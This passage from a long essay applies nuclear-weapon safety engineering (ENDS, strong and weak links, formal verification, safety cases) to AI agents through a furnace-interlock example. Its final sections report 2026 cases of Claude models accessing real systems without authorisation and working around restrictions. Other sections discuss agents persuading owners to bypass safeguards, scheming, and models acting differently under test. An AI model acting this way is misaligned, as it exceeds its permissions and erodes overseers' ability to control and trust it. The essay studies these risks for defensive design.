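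ENDS belongs at level IV, and the modern nuclear weapon was the only example either publication gave for that level. Their civilian examples used other methods. At a New Mexico high school, Sandia's pilot programme combined cameras, sensors and metal detectors with a security guard and drug-testing kits for parents. Sandia Technology reports that fights fell by 75%, but also that the pilot cost more than most schools could afford. The Federal Aviation Administration adopted "surety principles" for its airline oversight system, though the principles Sandia National Laboratories named were better data and better information management. The brochure adds that San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit was using weapon surety principles in command and control to improve capacity and safety, but does not describe any device.

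Two products came somewhat closer to ENDS. Sandia's "smart" gun fires only for its designated user, so it resembles the coded locks of use control more than a strong link. Sandia was also studying window glass that breaks into slow-moving grains instead of flying splinters when a hurricane or bomb hits it. As with a weak link, the designer decides in advance how the glass will fail. Unlike a weak link, the glass only reduces the harm from an accident and doesn't make the worst outcome impossible.

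The brochure also gives a reason for caution about extending surety to AI. It says that software systems were growing tenfold in size and complexity every decade, while engineers' ability to certify them lagged far behind. Sandia therefore kept software out of every safety-critical part of a weapon. It was researching ways to build more trustworthy software but had not yet found one it would rely on for weapon safety.

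Outsiders liked the idea of surety more than the details. Sandia presented its surety method to engineers and officials at a workshop in Washington in September 1998. According to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia Washington workshop participants say 'surety' message needs refining, but idea sound* (1998), 78% of the outside participants strongly agreed that the method was worth developing further, and only 3% saw little value in it. Only 45% were similarly favourable about whether the workshop had been worth their time. The method's eight "approaches" to engineering proved too complicated to apply in a day. The organiser decided to keep them inside Sandia for a while and write a textbook.

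Support also varied by field. Participants from aviation safety, infrastructure protection, software reliability and school security generally embraced the method. Some of the groups doubted that it could add anything to fields such as reactor operation and the management of nuclear materials, where safety had been a priority for decades. Surety may mostly repeat what experienced safety engineers already do, or those engineers may have seen little reason to change methods that had worked well. The vote is better evidence of interest in the method than of its merit, because many of those invited were Sandia's partners or potential partners.

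Sandia set aside money to help establish an Institute for Surety Science and Engineering, with its own journal and annual awards. But there seems to be no public account of any industry adopting the full ENDS method, with its exclusion regions, strong links and weak links. Many industries use parts that fail on purpose, such as the fuse in a plug, but these did not originate at Sandia. The lack of adoption is only weak evidence against the principles, because few civilian products have consequences that justify the cost of a strong link, and chemical plants and railways can learn from their accidents, which the owners of nuclear weapons cannot risk doing. Still, anyone who applies ENDS to AI has no record of success in another industry to rely on.

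### Strategies for language models

The argument from unlisted accidents has a recent counterpart in AI. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that probabilistic risk analysis is impractical for systems built on large language models. That kind of analysis adds up the expected harm from every possible bad event:

R = Σ fᵢ × cᵢ

Here R is the total risk per year, fᵢ is how often event i occurs in a year, and cᵢ is the harm it does. A flood that comes once in 50 years and costs £1 million contributes £20,000 a year. The sum is easy to calculate once the events are listed. But nobody can complete the list for a language model, and attackers will change their behaviour to exploit whatever it leaves out.

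They recommend strategies that work without probabilities, drawing on a catalogue of more than 100 from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. One of these is robustness, which means making a system stronger than it needs to be. They argue that engineers who do this don't have to predict exactly how people will use the system. This is close to the central argument for ENDS, but their examples, such as lifts and aircraft, have a known kind of load, while the load on a language model is harder to define. An engineer can make a lift cable ten times stronger than necessary without knowing who will ride in the lift, because every passenger pulls on the cable in the same way.

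Gutfraind and Bier do not mention ENDS, despite their title, but several of the strategies resemble its principles.

| ENDS principle | Nearest strategy in the catalogue | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Firebreaks, and "sandboxing", which restricts a system's users, inputs or environment | ENDS encloses the parts that can cause the disaster and tightly controls the one way in |
| Incompatibility | No close match in the published summary | A strong link opens only to a signal that accidents will not imitate |
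| Inoperability | Self-disablement and sacrificial parts | Self-disablement is programmed, while a weak link fails because of its material |
| Independence | Several layers of defence, such as different kinds of filter | ENDS needs an argument that the layers will not fail together |

The sacrificial part looks most like a weak link but has nearly the opposite purpose. In the catalogue, it gives up a less important function so that the system can keep working, whereas a weak link stops the weapon from working. A chatbot that drops its image tool under heavy load but keeps answering questions has a sacrificial part. To have a weak link, it would need a part whose loss left it unable to do the dangerous thing.

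The catalogue also includes fail-safe design, and the suggested AI version is a system that hands control to a person when something abnormal happens. Unlike a strong link, such a system relies on detecting the abnormality.

The evidence that these strategies help is thin. It comes from one project, a question-answering system that combined a language model with a store of documents and sometimes made up answers. Reviewers judged 15% of the strategies in the catalogue highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31%. This suggests that the catalogue can give engineers useful ideas, but it does not show how many false answers those ideas prevented. The study also did not consider attacks, although a large part of the argument for avoiding probabilities is that no one can list every possible attack.

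Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge limits to their approach. They warn that overlapping safety systems can create new ways to fail, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They also expect engineers to move back towards using probabilities as data on AI failures accumulate, an option Sandia never had with nuclear accidents.

### Roger's comparison and the missing application

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, writes in notes on Schelling's *Arms and Influence* and Schlosser's *Command and Control* that strong links and weak links, together with one-point safety, probably prevented some accidental nuclear explosions. These measures required technical insight and determined people to push them through, and he suspects that AI safety may be similar. He guesses that some of what nuclear safety engineers know about handling uncertain risks and setting priorities might transfer.

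Roger's lesson is that technical safety work can change the outcome, and he hopes to borrow knowledge about judgement, not hardware. This is a much smaller claim than that ENDS would work for an AI model. The historical part of the claim is plausible but difficult to check, because nobody can count the explosions that safety work may have prevented. The four accidents from Goldsboro to Thule cannot settle it, because they all happened before Sandia developed ENDS.

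Nobody seems to have published an application of the whole ENDS scheme to a general-purpose AI model. A complete application would have to identify the hazard in the model and the barrier that encloses it. It would have to specify a signal that opens the barrier and give a reason to think that ordinary text will never contain that signal by accident. It would also have to name an essential part that fails before the barrier does, and explain why the safeguards would not all fail together.

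The nearest precedent dates from 1997, when Sandia's engineers considered how nuclear power plants could adopt modern digital controls, including neural networks, the technology on which today's AI models are built. Plant operators were reluctant to upgrade because of the cost and because they did not know what regulators would accept. *Cost-effective instrumentation and control upgrades for commercial nuclear power plants* proposed installing a separate hardware "administrator", designed on surety principles, in parallel with the new controls. The surety principles would apply only to the administrator, so the plant could buy the rest of its equipment, including neural networks, off the shelf.

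## The case for using them only in simple devices around an AI model

The 1997 proposal for nuclear plants left the neural network unchanged and put the safety principles into a separate device. A middle view of ENDS and AI is that the principles should only be used in this way. On this view, an AI model can't be a strong link because nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, but a strong link can be placed between the model and a dangerous action. This link would be an interlock, which blocks the action until set conditions are met.

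*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives the historical argument for keeping such devices simple. Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on the safety of complex systems for almost 40 years, credits the prevention of accidental detonations to isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, and to the simple mechanical parts that implemented them with very high assurance and without software. For future nuclear command systems, Leveson recommends replacing software with hardware wherever hardware is easier to assure. Leveson also recommends ruling out AI completely, on the grounds that nobody can show it is trustworthy now or in the foreseeable future.

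Palomares and Thule, the accidents Leveson mentions, predate ENDS, so the burned circuit boards are better evidence for simplicity. Leveson also acknowledges that complex software can be reliable. The Space Shuttle's flight software was advanced for its time and had extremely few errors, but its engineers had carefully worked out its requirements. A language model learns from examples, and nobody writes down the rules it follows.

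Leveson's objection is about assurance, not ability, so AI's enormous improvement since 2019 does not by itself answer it. New Lines Institute (2026) still finds that general-purpose models cannot meet the bar for safety-critical uses, because they are not reliable enough and are hard to interpret or to intervene in internally while they run. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, observe that engineers turn from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" as systems contain more AI, which they think is the wrong direction.

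A language model is also weak as a strong link because developers train it to respond to almost any text, whereas a strong link ignores every signal except one. A developer could tell the model to open a valve only when it receives a certain password. But the model would hold that password, which breaks Sandia's rule that a weapon must not contain its own unique signal. The model might also repeat the password by mistake or open the valve without it.

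### Proving that something never happens

Sandia can't avoid digital technology altogether. Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods*, explain that nuclear weapons are gaining more digital components so that they can adapt to changing threats. They consider testing and simulation sufficient for physical behaviour such as heat transfer, but not for digital systems. An engineer who has tested a metal part at 90 and 100 degrees can be fairly confident how it will behave at 95, whereas changing one bit can make a program do something completely different.

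Sandia therefore uses formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for examining every behaviour that a design allows. They work on a state machine, a description of the conditions a device can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues (2017), in *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls*, use the example of a gate with a card reader. The gate is closed or open. The reader is ready, reading a card, or has accepted one. That makes six combinations, and the owner wants to know that the gate is never open unless the reader has accepted a card:

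AG ¬(gate = open ∧ reader ≠ accepted)

"AG" means "in every state, on every possible path". To check the property, a computer starts with the gate closed and the reader ready, and follows every event:

1. From closed and ready, inserting a card leads to closed and reading.
2. From closed and reading, a bad card leads back to closed and ready. A good card leads to open and accepted.
3. From open and accepted, a person pushing through leads back to closed and ready.

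No other event changes anything, except switching the power off. The gate can therefore reach only three of the six combinations, and it is open in just one of them, after the reader has accepted a card. This holds for any sequence of events, including sequences that nobody has thought of. A million successful tests would not establish this, because the next test might involve a sequence that had not been tried.

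Mayo (2017) states in *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World* that such a proof covers only the requirements a developer has written down and is valid only within the model. The gate proof does not cover a stolen card or a person who climbs over the gate. It would also no longer describe the real gate if a power cut left it open, because the state machine has a single "off" state that doesn't record the gate's position, and the model treats the gate as closed when the power returns.

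Sandia's engineers also have to show that the finished program behaves like the state machine. *Q* (Pollard, Armstrong and colleagues, 2022) describes the tools they use. One program checks the state machine against its requirements. Another checks that everything the controller's code can do corresponds to something the state machine allows. Morris Wright and colleagues add a compiler that comes with its own mathematical proof, which extends the argument to the instructions the chip runs. But a person still has to translate a written document into the state machine by hand.

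### Why the device has to be simple

The number of combinations multiplies as a design grows. One gate and reader have six combinations, but ten such pairs running in parallel have about 60 million. Pollard and colleagues report that this growth is often a practical problem even for small designs with more than two or three parallel parts, and that the resulting files can reach many gigabytes.

Weapon controllers suit the method because their behavior is simple, even though their requirements are complex. Sandia also adapts the design to suit the proof. According to Morris Wright and colleagues, applying an arbitrary technique to an arbitrary design is "doomed to failure". Smith goes further in *Synthesis of Correct Digital Controller Models from Specifications by Model Transformation*, where a computer builds the controller from a rough sketch and a list of requirements, so nobody has to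 search a finished design for errors. The prototype handles "never" requirements, such as never letting two traffic lights at a junction be green at once.

A language model is far outside this range. If its vocabulary has 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 pieces, and models routinely accept much longer ones. Formal tools can often deal with huge groups of states together, so size may not be the worst obstacle. The developer also has to write the requirement in terms a computer can check. A computer can look up "the gate is open" in the state machine, but nothing in a language model plainly corresponds to "this advice will get someone killed". *Building Automated Proofs of Refinement Between State Machines and C* (Pollard, 2024) also lists limited support for floating-point numbers, the kind with a decimal point that neural networks use throughout, among the tools'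 remaining problems.

Even small digital controllers are hard to assure. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) sets out a seven-year, $45 million research programme because existing methods are slow, costly and rarely work on more complex technology. Its test devices are state machines running on a simple chip. One exercise is to build a completely secure controller regardless of cost, which the planners assume is impossible. The programme concentrates on controllers that fail to work when needed, so it is more relevant to the "always" requirement than to the "never" requirement. Still, if a laboratory with Sandia's experience needs this much research to assure such a small device, a general-purpose model will not soon meet the same standard.

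### Certifying the AI itself

Sandia has a separate line of research on whether AI can be trusted in high-consequence work. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) sets a five-year goal of moving towards a certification process. The method comes from computer simulation, where Sandia has spent decades working out how far to trust predictions it can't fully test.

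Reviewers of a simulation collect evidence under several headings, such as whether the code is correct, whether the results match experiments and how uncertain the results are. They grade the evidence under each heading on a four-level scale, and a decision with worse consequences needs a higher level. For uncertainty, the lowest level relies on judgement alone, while the highest requires a comprehensive analysis and independent review. For AI, Acquesta adds the quality of the training data and how well people can explain the model's output.

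Some of the method doesn't transfer easily to machine learning, because reviewers can ask whether a simulation solves its equations correctly, but a machine learning model does not start with equations. Acquesta finds that the method fits best in scientific machine learning, where a neural network replaces or corrects part of a simulation. Such a network has a much narrower use than a general-purpose model, and its errors are easier to recognise because engineers know roughly what the physics should look like.

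*Toward Certifying Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Darling, Milewicz and colleagues, 2024), also from Sandia, describes current certification schemes as ill-equipped for machine learning. It proposes assessing trustworthiness throughout development, much as software engineers test small units and then the complete program. The work was still under way in 2025. *A Systems Perspective on Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from the engineering society INCOSE for a talk by the head of Sandia's trusted AI research, describes an "effort to develop a certification process" and says the talk will cover the remaining gaps. Sandia News' *AI and Computing*, a list of the laboratory's recent achievements, includes an in-house chat tool and an AI strategy but no completed certification process.

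Even a finished certification process would differ from ENDS. It would show a decision-maker how much evidence supports a model in a particular use. A strong link has to prevent the dangerous action when the rest of the system has gone wrong, including when a certified model malfunctions.

### Actions that may happen only once

Sandia's latest work on software for irreversible actions shows what a digital strong link could look like. *Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software* (Williams, 2026) considers operations that are "at-most-once, requiring authorization". The device must be able to perform them, but never early, more than once or without a person's consent. Examples are opening the outer door of a space station's airlock and releasing the safety restraint on a roller coaster.

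Such a device should not automatically try again after a failure. Williams compares the risk to a card payment that goes through but whose confirmation gets lost, so the computer treats it as failed and charges the customer again. It is better for an airlock door to stay shut until someone gives fresh authorisation.

Williams assumes that radiation, fire or a crash will sooner or later flip a bit and make the processor jump straight to the dangerous part of the program. The hardware must therefore be unable to act until three signals have arrived from outside, from at least two independent sources:

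- a person's authorisation, which may come in advance;
- evidence from sensors that conditions are right;
- a command to act now.

For the airlock, the sensors would have to show that the inner door is closed and that the pressure is the same on both sides of the outer door. Each signal brings the hardware one stage closer to working. At the start, the hardware can't accept the settings it needs, so it won't respond if the processor sends a command too early.

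As with the unique signal, the device must never store the codes. Williams also advises against comparing an incoming code with a correct copy, because one fault in the comparison could let any code through. The signals should instead carry data that the hardware needs to operate, just as a lock needs the shape of the key.

Leaving hardware switched off until it is needed also makes a false signal less likely to get through. If each of several similar bits has a chance p of being flipped by radiation, Williams puts the chance of a false signal at about 2p² when the input is off, because an extra bit has to flip. With p at one in 1,000, that is one in 500,000, compared with one in 500 when the input is always on. The calculation assumes that the flips are independent.

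The full design should withstand any two independent faults that still leave the software running. Williams supports this by working through the possible jumps between states, not by exposing a device to radiation or fire. Williams also states that the technique does not prevent cyber attacks or the misuse of trusted channels. This limit matters for AI because an agent normally acts through channels its owner has given it. An engineer adapting the design for an agent should let the agent supply the command but neither of the other two signals.

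### An AI agent runs the furnace

Suppose a family lets a general-purpose AI agent run its gas furnace. The agent reads the weather forecast, the price of gas and the family calendar, and decides when to heat the house. Unlike the controller in the furnace adapted from Covan's work, this agent can't send the pattern that opens the gas valve.

The main danger is still gas flowing without a flame. Each failed attempt to light the burner releases a little gas, and an agent told to keep the house warm has a reason to keep trying, so the furnace locks after one failed attempt. Unlocking it is an at-most-once operation and needs a person every time.

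| State of the interlock | Gas valve | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Shut | A person turns a key at the furnace: go to Ready |
| Ready | Shut | The agent asks for heat: go to Preparing |
| Preparing | Shut | The fan has cleared the burner and the igniter is hot: go to Lighting. Either check fails: go to Locked |
| Lighting | Open for up to five seconds | A sensor detects a flame: go to Burning. No flame in time: go to Locked |
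| Burning | Open | The agent stops asking for heat: go to Ready. The flame or the air flow fails: go to Locked |

The key supplies the enabling signal. Its notches move pins in a particular order as a person pushes it in, and no computer in the house stores the pattern. Each turn unlocks the furnace once, so leaving the key in doesn't unlock it again. The agent cannot turn the key unless the family also gives the agent a household robot, in which case they should keep the key out of the robot's reach.

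The barrier is a locked metal box that contains the interlock, the valve's electrical drive and the ends of the sensor wires. The agent's only connection to the box is a wire that can be on or off. The box has no network connection, and nobody can change the interlock's program without opening the box. The sensors connect directly to the interlock because if their readings passed through the agent's computer, the agent could report a flame that wasn't there.

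A computer can check this design completely, because five states, six readings of the five-second timer and 32 combinations of the five on/off inputs (the agent's wire, the key and the three sensors) make only 960 cases. The check would expose mistakes that a tester could easily miss. One such mistake would be to let the agent cancel its request during Lighting, which this design doesn't allow. The agent might then start and cancel repeatedly, releasing gas each time without ever triggering the lock.

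The check allows the agent's wire to switch on or off at any moment, so the result holds for any agent, however capable or hostile. Pollard and colleagues likewise assume that everything outside the program they are verifying can do anything. This is the best argument for the middle view, because the engineer doesn't need to understand the AI model, and a cleverer model can still only switch the wire on or off.

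The arrangement suits other agents whose dangerous actions pass through a single point, such as one that pays the family's bills.

| ENDS part | Counterpart around an AI agent | Furnace | Bill payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link | An interlock in the only path to the dangerous action | The valve interlock | A bank system that holds large transfers until the owner approves them |
| Unique signal | An authorisation that the agent can't produce, read or copy | The pattern on the key | A code from a device that the owner carries |
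| Exclusion region | An area, physical or digital, that the agent can't enter | The metal box | A separate computer that holds the credentials for releasing money |

The weak link is harder to match. In a weapon, the barrier around the exclusion region mainly keeps out energy, but around an agent it has to keep out commands and information, which can enter through a forgotten password or a maintenance account as easily as through a wire.

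An interlock can prevent an action but can't compel one, so the agent could still leave the heating off until the pipes freeze. A second simple device can deal with that. Mayo gives a computer-checked proof that an idealised thermostat keeps an object between two temperatures. It adds a pulse of heat at regular intervals whenever the temperature is below a threshold. If the temperature starts between the following limits, it stays there:

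lowest = the smaller of H / (e^α − 1) and (T* − ε) × e^(−α)

highest = T* + ε + H

Here T* is the threshold in degrees above the outdoor temperature, H is the rise from one pulse, ε is the margin within which the thermostat's output may be uncertain, and α is the rate at which the house loses heat. Suppose it is freezing outside, the threshold is 20 degrees, each pulse adds 3 degrees and the margin is half a degree. With α at 0.1, the house stays between 17.6 and 23.5 degrees. The family could let the agent move the threshold within a narrow range, which would widen these limits slightly.

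The guarantee depends on α. If someone leaves the windows open and α rises to 0.3, the house can cool to 8.6 degrees even with a pulse at every interval. The proof would still be correct, but its assumption about α would no longer hold for this house.

### Where the interlock does not help

The agent can't turn the key, but it can send the owner a message saying that the flame sensor is dusty, the fault is harmless and the furnace needs a restart. The message might even be an honest mistake. The owner is cold and has no easy way to check. Here the owner is the trusted channel being misused, a kind of misuse that Williams leaves out.

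The damage is limited for the furnace because turning the key allows only one more attempt, with at most five seconds of gas, after the fan has cleared the burner. To cause an explosion, the agent would probably have to persuade the owner to do something much stranger, such as bypass the flame sensor. The bill payments have no equivalent protection, because the bank can confirm that the owner approved a transfer but no sensor can detect whether the owner had a good reason. An interlock is much stronger when it measures the safe condition than when it depends on someone's judgement. Requiring a second person's approval, like the rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, would help only if the agent could not persuade both people.

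Another difficulty is that, as Leveson argues, many modern accidents happen even though every component does what its designers specified. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The software, also working as specified, treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed.

The same could happen in the house. Suppose the agent also controls a powerful kitchen extractor fan. With the windows shut, the fan can draw the furnace's exhaust back down the flue and fill the rooms with carbon monoxide. The fan, the furnace and the interlock all work, and every property the engineers proved still holds. The engineers could add a carbon monoxide sensor to the interlock, but only if they had thought of the problem. Each new appliance the agent controls adds more combinations to consider.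 Leveson's history supports using simple devices, but according to Leveson's theory, a proof about one device does not make the house safe.

The largest gap is harm that the agent can cause without operating a valve. If the owner smells gas and asks the agent about it, the agent might answer that the smell is normal. It might also write faulty control software that a manufacturer installs in 10,000 other furnaces. Text causes harm when someone acts on it, perhaps months later and in another country, so there is no single path on which to put an interlock. The developer could block all of the model's output, but the model would then be useless, like a weapon that can't detonate because its barrier has no opening.

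Checking the output is a weaker alternative. Sandia National Laboratories reports that it has developed a way to automatically compare a language model's answers with a store of trusted facts, because the models' errors make them hard to use for high-consequence decisions. This could catch a wrong melting point, but not an error on a subject the store doesn't cover or a correct answer that helps someone build a bomb.

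Interlocks can still protect the machines that receive bad code. If each of the 10,000 furnaces had its own interlock, the faulty software could leave the houses cold but could not keep gas flowing without a flame. This protection doesn't extend to people who believe bad advice, because engineers can fit interlocks only to machines.

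## The case that a system without a defined operating environment cannot be covered

A computer could check every case of the furnace interlock because an engineer had written down all its states and all the signals it could receive. Nobody can write such a list for the AI model behind the interlock. According to one argument, this means nobody can claim that the model itself is safe, however well its developer built it, until someone states what it will do and where.

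*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes this argument about the military use of general-purpose models. It uses "safety" in the older engineering sense of preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. On this definition, a translation error that may only inconvenience a tourist can be deadly in military targeting. The paper reports that the Israeli military has used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls when identifying targets, despite evidence that the models handled Arabic poorly. A general translation score could not show whether the errors were acceptable, because that depends on how people use the translations.

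Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that nobody can assess "general" safety, because an assessment has to trace how a system's failures lead to harm, and without a stated use the possible harms are endless. They compare this with type certification in aviation, in which a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No regulator certifies vehicles in general, and they think it makes no more sense to treat a model's results on puzzles as evidence that it can gather intelligence or recognise targets.

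The argument applies even to models that work well, because a better model attracts more uses, and each new use puts it in surroundings that nobody has assessed. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) also starts from the premise that the risks of a general-purpose system are difficult to identify in full, but it recommends several layers of defence, so that no single layer has to be perfect, and mentions ENDS as an example from another field. Layers probably do help, but Sandia used its layers to bring a known hazard below a stated limit. A developer who can't state the hazard or the limit can't tell how many layers are enough.

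### What a safety case claims

Much of the dispute concerns the term "safety case", which in safety engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined operating environment. Engineers making a safety case for a hospital's insulin pump might specify the patients, wards and range of doses. They would then argue that a dangerous overdose is rare enough under those conditions, but that argument would not cover the same pump in an ambulance.

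Khlaaf and Myers West object to how AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to a robustness target "set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West say this gets the order backwards, because a safety case has to show that a system meets a target someone has already set. If bridge builders could use the safety case to choose the load a bridge must carry, they could choose one low enough for any bridge to pass.

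They also criticise the "affirmative case", in which a developer argues that its models will not autonomously try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. This claim is not quantified, and they point out that developers have not defined "catastrophe", "undermine" or "autonomously". The rules for nuclear weapons are much more exact, and even specify the yield that counts as a nuclear detonation.

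Another complaint, from Khlaaf and Myers West, is that AI companies now both measure risks and decide whether they are acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy experts measure a risk and society decides whether to accept it. The Walske criteria are an awkward precedent for Starr's view because a Pentagon official set them after hearing from Sandia's engineers, though the laboratory that had to meet the limits did not set them itself.

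This criticism is partly about vocabulary and is not entirely fair, since under DeepMind's definition developers should consider the "deployment context". Renaming the companies' documents would resolve the complaint about terms, but a hospital still couldn't tell whether a claim with no stated conditions covers the hospital's intended use.

### Three documents

Makers of self-driving cars have a similar difficulty, since nobody can list everything that might happen on a road. They therefore write an operational design domain, which sets out the conditions in which the automated system is designed to work, and make no safety claim outside it. The industry uses a definition from the engineering society SAE International that includes geography, weather, time of day and road features. A robotaxi company might claim only that its cars can drive themselves in one mapped city, at up to 45 miles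 an hour, when it is not snowing.

Within that domain, a child may still run into the road in a way no engineer has foreseen. But engineers know roughly how fast a child can run and how far away the car's sensors can detect one. If it starts to snow, the car can pull over.

The nearest equivalent for a general-purpose model is the developer's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model, such as build weapons or defraud people. Developers also use the policy in testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for two of its Claude models includes tests of how they behave around policy violations.

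| Document | What it fixes | What it leaves open | What happens at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile-to-target sequence | The range of normal conditions and the kinds of accident a weapon may meet | The order, combination and severity of events in a real accident | The weapon may stop working but must stay safe |
| Operational design domain | Where, when and in what weather a car may drive itself | What other people on the road will do | The car stops safely or hands over to a driver |
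| Usage policy | The purposes that the developer forbids | Every permitted purpose, with its users, data and tools | The model may refuse, but if nobody detects the violation it carries on |

The documents for the weapon and the car describe physical conditions, which instruments can measure, but a usage policy mostly describes people's purposes. Suppose a nurse, a would-be poisoner and the parent of a toddler who has swallowed some tablets all ask, in the same words, how much paracetamol is fatal. The same answer is correct for all three. Only the poisoner has broken the policy, and nothing in the message shows it.

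Without a measurable boundary, a developer also cannot use the compromise between "always" and "never" that weapon designers rely on in accidents. Nobody has defined the conditions in which a general-purpose model need not work. If it shut down whenever a request looked unusual, it would stop working for the parent as well as the poisoner, and much of what people want from such a model is help with unusual requests.

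### Hazard energies instead of accidents

ENDS offers a partial answer to Khlaaf and Myers West, because Sandia developed it after finding that the written list of environments was incomplete. Weaver recounts that in 2008 a maintenance crew entered a Minuteman III silo to look at a faulty sensor and found that a fire had burned there unnoticed five days earlier. The causes included a power interruption, a battery charger leaking hydrogen, a flammable shotgun case and a lot of duct tape. The fire did not damage the warhead, so it did not test the safety design. But hardly anyone would have predicted that combination of causes, while anyone listing dangerous energies would probably include heat.

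The designer needs only a list of the kinds of energy the barrier must handle, alone or together. That list is short, even though fire, crushing and lightning can combine in countless ways.

A weapon can therefore be safe in surroundings nobody has described, as long as its designers know what could set it off. They still need to write down the limits of normal conditions, but that is less than the full description Khlaaf and Myers West seem to require.

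Some AI developers already limit their claims by the type of hazard. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argues that the company's models from summer 2025 do not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes threats driven mainly by people's deliberate harmful actions. The report specifies a source of harm, much as a weapon designer specifies heat or electricity, rather than where the model will run.

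*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a "scheming inability safety case", where scheming means knowingly and deceptively pursuing an aim that conflicts with the developer's. The paper tests two abilities that it presents as necessary for scheming. Situational awareness is working out facts about the setting and using them, and stealth is reasoning about oversight and how to avoid it. The paper argues that a model that fails the tests very likely can't scheme successfully once it is in use.

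The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm hardly needs a defined environment. An unloaded gun can't fire, no matter where it is kept. But the argument holds only while the model lacks the ability, and developers are trying to make their models more capable.

### What would count as energy

To apply the ENDS reply more widely, a developer would need to find an equivalent of energy for a model, something that must pass a barrier before harm can happen and that the barrier can detect without having to assess the whole situation. Electricity would not work, because cutting the power prevents a model from doing useful work as well as harm.

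Text is the obvious candidate, since it makes up most of a model's input and output, but it is also how the model does its useful work. Unlike the signal that enables a weapon, which looks like nothing else around it, a model's harmful instructions and answers look like its useful ones and can be identical to them, as the question about paracetamol shows.

Text also has no threshold below which it is harmless, whereas a weapon can tolerate a little stray energy. If a filter lets through 1% of messages, one of them might contain a bank's password, and that single message would be enough for a thief.

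A narrower candidate is dangerous information, such as how to make a biological weapon. Few people have a good reason to ask for it, so a filter could block it with little effect on everyone else. This is probably the best match for a model that only answers questions, because it relies on rarity, as a strong link does. But the filter has to recognise the meaning of a message, and the most capable tool for that is another AI model. Many harmful outputs, such as a mistranslated sentence in a phone call, also contain nothing secret.

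For an AI agent, the closest match is its access, meaning the passwords, accounts and machine controls through which it acts. The furnace interlock works because an engineer can list these, remove some and check that they are gone. But the family, the bank and the hospital each decide which passwords to give their agent, and the model's developer does not control those decisions. An engineer can therefore draw up a short list of hazards for each deployment but not for the model as a whole, so Khlaaf and Myers West are largely right on this point.

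### When the source of trouble can plan

ENDS is also designed on the assumption that the danger comes from accidents, rather than from people looking for weak points. Suppose that one in a million randomly worded messages gets past a model's safeguards. Someone sending 20 messages a day would take about 137 years on average to get past them by accident. Someone trying to do it can learn from each refusal, then post the successful wording online for thousands of others to use. The one-in-a-million figure would still be correct for random messages, but it would be almost useless for estimating the risk.

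Nuclear weapon engineers treat deliberate misuse as a separate problem, and many experts consider it the harder one. Weaver describes a 2012 workshop on the safety and security of US nuclear weapons, where participants were generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads but were far more concerned about cost, command and control, and changing security threats such as cyber attacks. Engineers can separate safety from security partly because a saboteur has to get past guards to reach a weapon, whereas someone who wants to misuse a public AI model uses the same chat window as everyone else.

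An AI agent may itself make plans, whereas a weapon does not look for a way around its own strong link. An agent that cannot finish a task may look for another way to finish it, and a more capable agent will find more ways.

Engineers may also learn less from testing a system that can plan, because it might recognise the laboratory and behave differently there. A weak link melts at the same temperature in a laboratory as in a burning aircraft.

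### Tests and real use in 2026

In some 2026 tests, developers gave their models an incorrect description of the operating environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

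A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, obtained restricted data and exceeded the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. US federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

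Most of the detailed cases of unintended behavior in Anthropic's evaluations of Claude arose from ordinary tasks such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data, according to a Korean forum's summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). A strong link locks after one wrong signal, but when Claude could not finish a task as given, it usually worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

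Anthropic thinks some of these failures might not have happened if the test tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. This supports Khlaaf and Myers West, because a defined operating environment would include all three. But Anthropic adds that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, so developers can't count on customers to define them.

The October cases show that the testers had not settled the boundary between tests and the real world. Because the cases come from both tests and internal use, they do not show that Claude behaves better when someone is testing it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which makes the tests safer but less like the work that customers give the model.

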